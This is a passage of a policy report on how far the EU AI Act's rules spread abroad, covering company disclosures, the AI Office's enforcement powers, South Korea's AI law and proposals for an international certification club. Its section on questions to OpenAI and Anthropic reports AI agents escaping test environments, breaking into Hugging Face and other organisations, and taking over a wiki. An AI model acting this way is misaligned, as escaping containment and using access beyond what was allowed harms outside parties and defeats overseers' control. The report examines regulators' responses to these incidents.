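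The proportion is difficult to interpret because the article does not give the number of companies that cited the Act or the share of the sample based in the EU. It also does not explain how the foundation selected the companies. If, for example, 2,400 of 3,000 companies were based outside the EU, and 300 companies cited the Act, half of them from outside, the headline "nearly half" would be accurate. But only about 6% of the foreign companies would have cited the Act, compared with 25% of those in the EU.

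Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) went further and described nearly half of the companies citing the Act as having no legal obligation to follow it. A company's headquarters location is not enough to establish this, because the Act binds foreign providers that sell in the EU and can also apply when people there use the output of a system supplied from abroad. An American company that sells hiring software in Germany may cite the Act because it is legally bound by it. Its compliance counts as diffusion only if it also changes the software it sells in the United States.

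A company can also cite the Act without complying with it. It might mention the Act in an annual report as a business risk, as it does exchange rates, and change nothing. The Brussels Times article warned that influence is not the same as impact. The data are also weak evidence about frontier developers, since most of the almost 3,000 companies in the sample must be businesses that do not train frontier models.

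*Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models and datasets. It covered the descriptions developers attach to their work, discussions among users, and commits, which are dated records of changes to files. Two people sorted each item by hand into six categories, such as statements about compliance and claims that the Act does not apply.

Explicit references to the Act were rare, and most stated who was responsible for compliance without explaining how anyone had achieved it. Commits can be better evidence than company disclosures because they record what changed and when. But developers can change a model without naming the law that prompted the change, so the study probably misses some of the Act's effects.

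### Products that companies delayed or withheld

When a company keeps a product out of the EU, or adapts it only for the EU, that is evidence against de facto diffusion. It is evidence against the spread of the AI Act's rules only if the Act caused the decision. *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025), an article by the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, describes several cases caused by other laws.

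| Product | What the company did | Law or authority behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Threads, Meta's social network | Delayed its EU launch | Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law |
| Paid versions of Facebook and Instagram | Offered them only in Europe | GDPR |
| Windows without Microsoft's media player or browser | Limited these versions to the EU | EU competition enforcement |
| Google's listings for comparison shopping sites | Changed them only in the EU | EU competition enforcement |
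| ChatGPT | Suspended it in Italy | Italian data protection authority |

The article also mentions Apple's decision not to offer its AI services to EU consumers. The article was published in January 2025, seven months before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began, so none of these cases occurred while those duties were in force. A company could still have held back a product because it expected future costs under the Act, but the timing makes privacy and competition law the better explanations for most of the cases.

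The cases help explain when companies make a separate version of a product for the EU. The Centre for European Reform argued that companies keep a change inside the EU when customers find it annoying or confusing, because they would lose users elsewhere if they made it there too. Apple, by contrast, dropped its own iPhone connector worldwide after the EU required a common charger, probably because making two kinds of phone is expensive.

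European governments and companies can also lose access to a model because of a US government decision. In June 2026, Anthropic cut access to two powerful models to comply with a US national security order, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). Including those models in a list of AI products missing from Europe would overstate the AI Act's effect.

Surveys that ask companies about delayed releases have the same problem. A useful survey would record which law caused each delay and whether the company later released the product. Readers would also need to know who paid for the survey, since companies that want a weaker law have a reason to blame that law for delays. The Centre for European Reform noted that many technology companies that threatened to leave Europe or withhold services later backed down. One reason may be that they earn a large share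 of their revenue there. Europe accounted for 22% of Meta's revenue and 24% of Apple's, according to annual reports the Centre cites.

### The AI Office's powers and staff

Until August 2026, the Commission largely depended on developers' cooperation to examine their models. In spring 2026, European officials wanted to study new models with advanced hacking skills. OpenAI approached the Commission and offered access. Talks with Anthropic about its Mythos model had made less progress after four or five meetings, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. A Commission spokesman said the AI Office would ensure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its enforcement powers began, IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported.

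Since 2 August, the AI Office has been able to require information from a provider and evaluate a model itself. The Commission can then order corrective measures, restrict a model's availability in the EU or impose a fine. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $600 million, far above the $1 million limit for a first violation in New York or Illinois. The Commission can also fine a provider for ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer.

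The AI Office has few people to check such answers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reported a reply to a member of the European Parliament from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. Virkkunen said the AI safety unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, out of more than 140 in the whole office. The two counts may come from different dates or rest on different definitions of the unit.

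If the 36 evaluators covered only the twelve companies with published frameworks, there would be three for each company. That may be enough to read documents and question a developer, but repeating a developer's most demanding tests would take much more work. In November 2026, several campaign groups and researchers urged EU leaders in an open letter to build more capacity to verify developers' claims. According to the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

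### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August, but accounts differ on the day. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dated them to 24 August. He is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, so he may have seen the letters. A legal briefing on Mondaq gave 29 August, which cannot be right for all the letters because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported them on 26 August. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn during the weekend of 29 August, which may be where the briefing got its date.

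Accounts also differ on who had to answer which questions. The Commission told AFP that it had contacted more than 30 companies, which it did not name, and that the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. Mondaq described two sets of questions. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. Mätzler wrote that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on their Article 55 duties.

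If Mondaq's account is correct, the figure of 30 refers to companies that had to answer questions about copyright and training data, and far fewer may have been questioned about severe risks. It would also mean that more than 30 providers had not published a training summary a year after the duty began. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Virkkunen said the AI Office had not sent requests to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some. A request does not prove a breach, but it suggests that the AI Office was still trying to secure basic compliance inside the EU.

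### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Incidents during safety testing were the first serious test of enforcement. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Officials quoted by Euronext said both companies told the Commission before the public knew. OpenAI also filed an EU incident report after its agents took over a German wiki (The Next Web, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*).

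These contacts are fairly good evidence that developers behave differently towards a regulator with a legal right to hear about incidents, though they are incomplete. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, but that the AI Office had learned of some through the press and lacked an overall picture. The Office sent both companies further questions on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

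There were probably at least two rounds of requests. Euronews had already reported requests to both companies on 14 October. The AI Office sent them after judging the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarised the Euronews report. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* counted two requests to each company and said the Commission received replies on 24 November.

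In its November questions, the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The answers could show in detail how practices have changed, which public documents don't. But it will be hard to attribute those changes to the EU, because a company whose models have just broken into other organisations has strong reasons to improve its testing anyway.

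In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January 2027. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the plans. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. It had not fined either company.

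A formal case would have to settle whether the Act covers what happened. The Act exempts some research, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that it never released. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission took that view, it could order a developer to contain its agents more securely during tests. The effect of such an order would probably extend beyond Europe, because a developer that tests a model once for all its markets could not change the test for Europe alone.

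## When a government copies foreign standards to help its exporters

The EU's AI Act binds foreign providers directly, so they don't need a matching law at home to sell there. OpenAI and Anthropic were selling models in the EU before any American legislature had passed a law like the Act's Article 55. Similarly, a Korean developer that meets the EU's requirements can sell there whether or not South Korea has a matching law, so passing one would not improve the developer's access. It is therefore hard to see why access to a large market would lead other governments to copy its rules.

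Officials also have to write and enforce a matching law, which binds even companies that have no plans to export. A government that copies a foreign standard to help its exporters must therefore expect the law to give them some benefit that they cannot get by complying with the standard on their own.

Recognition could provide that benefit. If the EU accepted tests done under the home country's rules, an exporter would not have to pay to test its product again under the EU's rules. The EU would want some assurance that the home country's tests were good enough, and a domestic law could help to provide it.

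Copying a foreign standard may also help exporters compete at home, which is the mechanism behind Vogel's California effect. An exporter that meets a strict foreign standard has costs that its purely domestic rivals avoid. It can remove their advantage by persuading its own government to impose the standard on everyone. In Vogel's account, German carmakers already built cars for the strict American market, so they had less to fear from strict European limits than their competitors did. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) describes the same process for EU rules, in which companies that operate both inside and outside the EU lobby other governments to move towards EU standards.

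### When a matching law is worth its cost

Let n be the number of exporting firms and s the amount that recognition saves each of them. Let r be the value to the government of the exporters' political support, v the value of the law for safety at home, and k the full cost of the law. The government gains from copying the standard if:

n × s + r + v > k

Suppose the law costs $100 million and recognition would save each of the country's two frontier developers $20 million. The total saving is $40 million, so recognition alone does not justify the law. That would take six such developers. With only two, the government also needs political support or safety benefits worth more than $60 million.

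The table keeps the two developers and the $100 million law, and varies the other benefits. All figures are invented and in $ million.

| Safety value at home (v) | Exporters' support (r) | Total benefit | Does the law pass? | Did market access decide it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | No | No |
| 50 | 0 | 90 | No | No |
| 50 | 20 | 110 | Yes | Yes |
| 70 | 0 | 110 | Yes | Yes |
| 120 | 0 | 160 | Yes | No |

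In the last row, the government would pass the law even if its companies sold nothing abroad. An observer who saw an exporting country with a European-style law might credit the EU market, although the safety benefits alone were enough. Market access changes the government's decision only when v is less than k and the exporters' benefits make up the difference.

Frontier AI is a difficult case for this mechanism. Few countries have more than a handful of frontier developers, so few companies could lobby for foreign standards at home. Their support is probably weak too, because Vogel's mechanism needs domestic rivals that do not export, and a company that can afford a frontier training run usually wants customers abroad. Almada pointed out that the companies that might lobby for EU rules can also lobby against them, if they find the rules too burdensome or can deal with them by selling a separate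 version in Europe. A developer that limits a safeguard to European users has little reason to ask its own government to require it at home.

### What the EU offers for a matching law

The saving per firm, s, depends on the foreign market's law, and under the GDPR it is large. If the European Commission decides that another country protects personal data adequately, companies can send data there from the EU without extra safeguards. Otherwise they usually need special contracts or similar arrangements. A company cannot obtain an adequacy decision for itself by complying, because the Commission assesses the country's law and its enforcement.

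The European Commission adopted adequacy decisions for Japan in 2019 and South Korea in 2021. Crum wrote that other countries have been keen to meet GDPR standards to keep data flowing, and cited Brazil's 2020 data protection law as an example of the GDPR's influence. His other example, California's 2018 privacy law, fits this motive less well because California has no adequacy decision of its own.

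Even a reward this large does not guarantee that a country's own citizens get the same protection, because a government can set different rules for people at home and abroad, much as a company can sell different versions of a product in different markets. As part of its arrangement with the EU, Japan adopted supplementary rules for personal data that arrives from the EU. Japanese companies have to follow these stricter rules for that data, but not for all the data they hold.

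The AI Act has no equivalent of an adequacy decision. The nearest provision is Article 39, which concerns notified bodies, the organisations that carry out outside assessments of some high-risk systems. An organisation in another country can do this work if the EU has an agreement with that country and the organisation meets the Act's requirements or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. Under Recital 127, the European Commission should actively pursue such agreements.

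Under these agreements, the EU would recognise an organisation's assessments against EU requirements. A laboratory in Seoul could qualify if South Korea had signed an agreement, even if the country had no AI law. Article 39 therefore gives governments a reason to negotiate with the EU and to support competent testing laboratories, but little reason to copy the Act.

The savings would also be small at first. A Korean company that can assess its own hiring software, for example, would save nothing from recognition of Korean laboratories. *Recital 125*, another explanatory passage (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), says that outside assessment of high-risk systems unrelated to products should be limited initially, partly because existing certifiers have experience mainly in product safety. Crum noted that providers of high-risk systems mostly certify themselves.

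Article 39 saves frontier developers nothing, because it belongs to the chapter on high-risk systems and the chapter on general-purpose models has no equivalent provision. Under current law, s is therefore zero for the duties in Article 55, and the condition becomes r + v > k.

The EU has given countries a somewhat better reason to align with its rules on the security of digital products. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, it may negotiate recognition agreements that take account of another country's technical development and how it checks that products comply, according to Springlex's *Article 34 Mutual recognition agreements* (2024), an unofficial copy of the provision. A country with a European-style testing system might therefore have a better chance of an agreement. The AI Act has no similar wording for frontier models.

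### What South Korea adopted

South Korea is the most useful case because its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers frontier models. Mondaq's *South Korea's New AI Basic Act* gives the current threshold as 10^26 training operations. A company whose system exceeds this threshold must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life cycle, and maintain a framework for monitoring risks and responding to incidents.

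These duties resemble those in Article 55, but the threshold is ten times the EU's and matches the one in the US state laws. Officials who wanted the EU to treat Korean oversight as equivalent would have had good reason to choose the EU's figure, so that both laws covered the same models.

The duties may have applied to no one when they began. The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria. This is hard to reconcile with data from the research organisation Epoch AI, cited in CSIS's comparison of frontier rules. As of May 2026, Epoch listed three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5), all released in 2025. But Epoch's figures are estimates, and the Korean criteria may include more than computation. If the government was right about Korean models, the clause could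 not have spared any Korean exporter a test in Europe.

South Korea's enforcement is also light. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,300. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum is almost 30,000 times higher. Korean authorities can impose a fine only after a company ignores an order to correct a violation, and the government promised at least a year without investigations or penalties. If South Korea asked the EU to rely on Korean oversight, it would have no enforcement record to show before 2027.

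South Korea's government gave mainly domestic reasons for the law. The science ministry described its main purpose as helping the country's AI industry grow, with basic safeguards against the risks of powerful systems. Exporters appear in the law as recipients of help with overseas expansion, alongside support for research, data infrastructure and start-ups. Mok (2026), in *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*, attributed the haste to the AI summit that Seoul hosted in 2024 and to politicians' wish to be at the forefront. This is a commentator's reading of their motives, but the government advertised the law as a world first, which fits that reading better than it fits an attempt to match the EU.

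Korean companies' responses show little sign of Vogel's mechanism. Mok cited a survey by the Startup Alliance, a Korean industry group, in which 98% of 101 AI start-ups had no system to comply. The group's co-head asked why South Korea had to be first. Start-ups are not the established exporters that would gain from burdening their rivals, so their complaints do not rule out lobbying by those exporters. Public support from large exporters would be much better evidence for such lobbying.

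South Korea also used its own market as leverage. Foreign AI companies must appoint a local representative if they have global revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $681 million), Korean sales of at least 10 billion won or a million daily users in the country. OpenAI and Google met these criteria when the law took effect, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026). In November, companies were still unsure how the law applied to them. ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reported criticism that it remained unclear who had which duties, and that there were no adequate procedures for assigning responsibility when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident.

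### Japan, Brazil, Canada and Vietnam

Like South Korea, Japan had aligned its data protection rules with the EU's and received an adequacy decision in return. Japan passed an AI law in 2025, but it promotes research and use of the technology and sets no fines. An undated article from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, described Japan's approach as one of voluntary frameworks rather than binding obligations. The EU offered neither government anything in return for following its AI rules, and both chose their own approach.

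This fits the adoption condition but doesn't prove it. Both countries wanted to build up their own AI industries, and by 2025 the US government was openly hostile to European digital rules. Either factor could have kept them from copying the AI Act even if the EU had offered recognition.

CEPA's article, apparently from 2025, found only two other large economies, Canada and Brazil, drafting frameworks similar to the EU's. Canada's government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Brazil's 2023 bill sorts AI systems into excessive, high and lower risk. Industry pressure weakened some of its high-risk provisions before the Senate approved it in late 2024 and sent it to the lower house. Vietnam's National Assembly passed a general AI law in December 2025 that also classifies systems by risk.

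Similar risk categories are poor evidence that a government copied the EU's rules to help its exporters. Brazil's and Vietnam's categories do not exempt developers in those countries from any test in the EU. The categories also mostly concern how people use a system, so a country could copy the whole high-risk part of the AI Act without regulating frontier developers.

Norway and Switzerland offer a clearer test of whether market access matters. Norway is incorporating the AI Act into its own law. It belongs to the European Economic Area, whose members take part in the EU's single market in return for adopting the relevant EU law. Norway is therefore copying the Act for market access, but the treaty that grants this access also obliges Norway to adopt the Act.

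Switzerland is outside that arrangement and chose not to copy the Act. CEPA reported that the Swiss authorities planned targeted changes to existing laws and wanted rules compatible with the EU's to avoid penalising Swiss companies. The government concluded that compatibility was enough for its exporters, as the adoption condition predicts when a company can enter the market by complying on its own.

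### CSIS's case for shared development

If market access gives governments so little reason to copy, the similarity between the EU's frontier rules and those of the US states needs another explanation. For CSIS, Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta compared six state bills with the Code of Practice's safety chapter, the commitments companies made in Seoul and a proposal by Anthropic. They doubted that a Brussels effect explained the common features and argued that the rules developed together.

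Their first argument is that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the first internationally influential document on frontier AI governance. Its computing threshold became the reference point for most of the state bills. EU negotiators, who were working on their own frontier chapter at about the same time, used it as a benchmark but settled on a lower number. The British government held the first AI safety summit within days of the order.

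They also traced the people involved. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio publicly supported SB 1047, California's earlier and stricter frontier bill. Soon after Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, Bengio began chairing the group that wrote the Code's section on technical risk mitigation. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice-chair of the Code's transparency group and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that Newsom commissioned after the veto. Many civil society groups worked on both sides of the Atlantic, and some shared funders. Legislators in different states coordinated with one another.

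Companies also linked the two places. Few can afford to develop frontier models, so the same ones (Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI) advised regulators in both. Many of the measures the regulators adopted were already company practice. The state bills also became more alike as they lost their most disputed provisions. Caroli and Mehta suggested that the final version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", after which the New York and Massachusetts bills moved quickly towards its approach.

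California's legislature cannot simply have been copying the EU when it wrote SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and would have put duties on the operators of computing clusters. According to CSIS, EU legislators never considered going that far. The later and weaker SB 53 looks more like the result of a veto and lobbying within California than a copy of EU rules.

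Shared experts do not rule out European influence, though. Bommasani could have taken ideas from the Code to California as easily as from California to the Code. Caroli and Mehta accepted that EU policy may have influenced the other frameworks. They also had a reason to play that influence down, because they were urging a US administration hostile to EU-style regulation to build on the state laws. Their explanation also cannot account for Brazil's bill, since they noted that the process included no voices from the Global South.

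Drafting records would help separate the two explanations. The Code sets four reporting deadlines: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. If a state had adopted all four soon after the Code appeared, copying would be the obvious explanation. California's ordinary deadline is also fifteen days, but one matching number could be a coincidence.

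Even clear copying would not establish a market-driven Brussels effect. Besides looking for lobbying by exporters, researchers could check whether companies with no European customers opposed the matching provision. They could also compare places that consulted the same experts but differ in how much their companies sell to the EU. Places that sell more should have moved closer to EU law if the market matters, whereas exports should make little difference if shared expertise better explains the similarity.

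Later changes to EU rules could provide another test of why other governments copied them. If the EU relaxed one of its frontier AI duties and exporters then persuaded their own governments to do the same, market access would be a likely reason. If other governments kept the duty because their advisers still considered it useful, shared expertise would be the better explanation.

### Selective copying and weaker copies

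Crum offered a related alternative to the Brussels effect, experimentalist governance, a term from the scholars Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. Under it, governments face the same problem but do not know which rules will work and have no central authority to tell them. They watch one another, copy the parts of each other's rules that seem useful and adapt them to local conditions. Their rules converge if some prove effective, but may stay different if the countries' circumstances differ.

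He thought the AI Act suited this process because much of it sets out procedures and leaves the detailed standards for later. It also combines two systems, with national authorities supervising most high-risk applications and the AI Office supervising general-purpose models. He thought other governments were unlikely to copy this whole structure but might well copy the Act's most specific rules, such as the list of banned uses.

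South Korea's law fits the general idea but not that detail. According to CEPA, it took up the EU's language of risk and transparency but left out the bans and made outside certification optional. Crum's theory also predicts that governments will learn from results, but there is less evidence of that. South Korea passed its law in December 2024, before the EU's frontier duties had begun, so its legislators could study the text of the AI Act but not its effects.

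Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, warned that copying could spread the Act's weaknesses. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act mainly on its power to regulate the single market and used the methods of product safety law. Those methods work best when a regulator can estimate how likely and how severe a harm would be, and less well for an injustice that is hard to quantify or for many small intrusions that add up to a serious one.

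Most national legislatures have no such limit on their powers and could protect rights directly, so Almada and Radu thought foreign governments were less likely to copy the Act than companies were to follow it abroad. But a government short of technical expertise might leave the difficult choices to the EU and adopt the Act's weaknesses along with its text. Brazil's legislators at first tried to avoid this. Almada described their bill as inspired by the AI Act but with stronger protection for fundamental rights.

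The warning applies less directly to severe risks from frontier models. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is closer to a product safety test than deciding whether a hiring system treats people fairly is. Almada and Radu themselves considered the duties for models with systemic risk stricter than other countries' practices at the time. Weak enforcement is probably the greater danger for frontier rules. CEPA reported that Peru had two AI laws that followed the EU's approach, but that analysts doubted its authorities had the oversight capacity to make them work.

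The EU can also influence other countries' laws through treaties. In *EU AI Act*, Greenleaf counted this as a kind of Brussels effect distinct from companies complying voluntarily and legislatures copying EU law directly. Almada and Radu described how the EU tried to align the Council of Europe's AI convention with the AI Act during negotiations. Switzerland plans to implement that convention, so the EU may have influenced Swiss law even though the Swiss rejected the Act as a model.

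### Competing through laxer rules

A government can also help its companies by regulating less than its neighbours. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold modelled this as a sequence of moves. A government regulates an activity within its borders. Companies then comply, leave the market or move the activity to a country with looser rules while still serving the same customers. The first government can tolerate the relocation or extend its law to what companies do abroad.

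The country with looser rules has its own reasons to attract these companies. Lancieri and colleagues gave the example of Ireland, which gained well-paid jobs and exports by offering technology companies low taxes and light regulation, while other EU countries bore much of the cost. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then offered similar incentives. Lancieri and colleagues saw a risk that AI companies would play governments off against each other in the same way and start a race to the bottom.

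A developer cannot escape the AI Act's safety duties by moving its laboratory abroad, but it may be able to avoid EU copyright law that way. Lancieri and colleagues noted that it is an open question whether that law covers training done elsewhere, so a developer has a reason to train outside the EU. Google did something similar when it scanned books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair use defence to copyright claims, and made the results available to users in Europe.

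The Act's reach can also limit the spread of safety rules. A country can attract a frontier laboratory with light regulation, and the laboratory can keep its European sales as long as the models it offers in the EU comply with EU law. The host country gets the jobs and investment, but models that the laboratory sells only outside the EU may face few safety duties, even if they are just as capable.

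The record so far is mixed. Lancieri and colleagues cited the veto of SB 1047 as a case of companies using international competition to defeat a safety bill. California, New York and Illinois have since passed frontier laws, which would be surprising in a simple race to the bottom, though California's law is much less demanding than the bill Newsom vetoed. Lancieri and colleagues also expected fragmented national rules with occasional cooperation. The frontier laws in South Korea and the US states have turned out more alike than they expected, perhaps because the laws require too little of companies to make moving worthwhile.

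Access to the American market can also discourage governments from copying the EU. Britain, Japan and South Korea all looked set to follow the EU's competition rules for large technology platforms, but according to a 2026 CEPA article, they narrowed their versions or held back on enforcement. South Korea's government refused to move its platform bill forward because it feared damage to trade with the United States. A frontier safety law might provoke less US opposition, since several US states have one. But if Washington did object, the lost trade would become part of k, and for South Korea it could far exceed what its developers might save on European tests.

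## Trade access that depends on a country's safety oversight

Under the AI Act, a developer can sell its models in the EU even if its home government has no AI safety law, provided the developer itself complies. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a trading system in which participating countries would refuse even a compliant developer's products until its home government had passed an adequate safety law and could enforce it.

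### How certification would work

A group of governments would first set up an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would write minimum standards with national regulators and certify the countries that met them. To be certified, a country would have to put the standards into law and have authorities capable of enforcing them. National regulators, rather than the IAIO, would normally license and inspect companies. The plan covers only civilian AI, not systems that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

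Trager and colleagues suggested that the standards might, for example, require a country to license models trained with more than 10^24 operations, companies that train models with more than a set amount of computation, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not provide computing power to unlicensed developers. The 10^24 threshold is a tenth of the EU's and a hundredth of the one in the US state laws. Regulators would have to adjust it as training methods became more efficient.

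Members would then allow imports of AI products only if every country in the supply chain was certified. The rule would also cover ordinary goods developed with AI. If a carmaker designed an engine with a model trained in an uncertified country, members could refuse to import the car. The carmaker would then have a reason to avoid that model, so its developer could lose customers even in non-member countries, if those customers export to members.

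Members could also stop selling specialised chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries. Existing agreements on missile, nuclear and chemical technology offer a model, because their members try not to sell to a country what another member has refused to supply.

Trade penalties often fail because each government would rather others bear the cost of imposing them. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggested adding the import ban, and possibly the chip ban, to the standards for certification. A member that kept trading with uncertified countries could then lose its own certificate.

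The plan gives governments an incentive to legislate that the AI Act does not provide. Members would exclude any laboratory whose government had no safety law, even if the laboratory tested its models thoroughly, so its best remedy would be to lobby for a law at home. The EU's adequacy decisions on data protection already work somewhat like this.

### Why the size of the club matters

Let G be the value to a country of full access to foreign markets, K the cost of adopting and enforcing the standards, and m the members' share of the world market. A country outside the club can still sell to other non-members, so joining gains it only m × G. If it cares only about access, it joins when:

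m × G > K, or m > K/G

If joining costs a country 40 (K) and access to the whole market is worth 100 (G), the country gains from joining only when members hold more than 40% of the market. If they hold 30%, joining brings in 30 and costs 40, so the country stays out.

Each new member makes the club more attractive to the next, so a small difference at the start can have a large effect. The table illustrates this with invented figures for five countries. Founders who join in either case hold the remaining 35% of the market. In the last column, country A also joins at the start, for reasons other than access.

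| Country | Share of world market | Members' share it requires (K/G) | Founders hold 35% | Founders hold 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | Stays out | Founder |
| B | 15% | 40% | Stays out | Joins, club reaches 60% |
| C | 10% | 55% | Stays out | Joins, club reaches 70% |
| D | 10% | 65% | Stays out | Joins, club reaches 80% |
| E | 20% | 90% | Stays out | Stays out |

The same process can run in reverse. If a founder with 30% of the market left the club, the club's share would fall from 80% to 50%. D, C and B would then leave in turn, reducing it to 15%. Trager and colleagues warned that the departure of a few key markets could weaken or end the stricter form of the agreement.

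Banning chip exports to non-members lowers the share of the market that members must hold before another country joins. In the first example, if losing the members' chips would cost a country another 20, it joins once members hold more than 20% of the market. A fairly small club could therefore attract others if it included the main chip suppliers and non-members could not get comparable chips elsewhere.

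Weak enforcement and retaliation both raise the market share a club needs to attract members. A club with 60% of the market has an effective share of only 30% if half of that market stays open to uncertified countries, so it offers them little incentive to join. If the US threatened trade penalties worth 30 against any country that joined, the cost of joining (K) would rise from 40 to 70, and the club would need 70% of the market.

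### Precedents in aviation, shipping and finance

The IAIO plan borrows from three bodies that assess governments. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines and airports and publishes the results, while national authorities impose the penalties. The US Federal Aviation Administration can ban a country's airlines if it finds the country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. Because the FAA assesses the country rather than each airline, a careful airline can lose its American routes if its home regulator is weak. China accepts foreign crew licences only if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's.

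The International Maritime Organization also audits governments. If a country falls short on key standards, other countries can detain its ships or refuse them entry to port. Ships from compliant countries may face delays and expensive inspections after using its ports. The penalty therefore affects companies that do business with the country, much as the AI import ban would affect the carmaker.

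The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list, which can make foreign banks more cautious about doing business there.

The clearest figures on compliance come from FATF. According to Trager and colleagues, 36% of countries complied with its 40 recommendations in 2012 and 76% in 2022. The increase fits the theory, but some of those countries might have tightened their laws without the threat of a listing. The increase also does not show that money laundering fell, which is hard to measure.

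Trager and colleagues compared 41 aviation accidents worldwide in 1944, when governments agreed to create ICAO, with 23 in 2019, after passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Flying clearly became much safer, but aircraft, navigation and pilot training also improved over that period, and the Second World War was still under way in 1944. Trager and colleagues attributed much of the direct effect on safety to national regulators, airlines and airports rather than to ICAO.

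A 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, and that those with enforcement provisions linked to trade or finance were the most likely to succeed. This is broader evidence for trade penalties, although governments may prefer to attach them to agreements they already expect to keep.

Governments can also comply only on paper, by passing a law without enforcing it. FATF separately assesses whether a country's controls work, using 11 intended outcomes. The 76% figure is based on the 40 recommendations, so it can include countries with good laws and poor enforcement. ICAO can declare a "Significant Safety Concern" when a country may be unable to oversee its airlines or airports properly. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, ICAO staff and experts from four countries trained officials there, and the country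 resolved the concern. The US still runs its own assessments, which suggests it does not want to rely on ICAO's audits alone.

### Tracing AI and auditing governments

A border official can tell which country's airline is landing but not which AI model helped design an engine. Trager and colleagues acknowledged that software is harder to control than physical goods. They pointed to forestry, where auditors follow certified wood through each company that handles it, and to digital marks that record where a file came from. A registry of advanced chips could also help authorities find where developers train large models.

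These methods would work best for frontier models themselves, because few companies make them and business customers usually know whose model they are buying. They would work less well for other goods, because an engineer can, for example, redraw a part on a model's advice without leaving any mark on the finished product. Members would then depend on manufacturers' declarations, spot checks and penalties for lying. Members could instead ban only the uncertified models themselves, which would be easier to enforce but would lower G and with it the incentive to join.

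Auditing a government is also difficult because the IAIO would have to judge whether a national regulator examines its developers properly without seeing everything the regulator sees. Trager and colleagues chose this arrangement because they feared that international inspectors could spread dangerous or commercially valuable training methods. As a result, the countries with the most capable models would probably face the least direct outside inspection.

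Trager and colleagues based their answer on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. After the Gulf War exposed secret nuclear sites in Iraq, the agency began to consider material from national intelligence services. It let only a few staff see this material and punished breaches of confidentiality. A government could recommend an AI safety standard to the IAIO without revealing the technical finding behind it, though other members would have less reason to trust the recommendation. Countries that doubted a certificate could also run their own assessments, as the US does in aviation. Trager and colleagues accepted that such procedures probably would not fully solve the problem.

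### Limits under trade law

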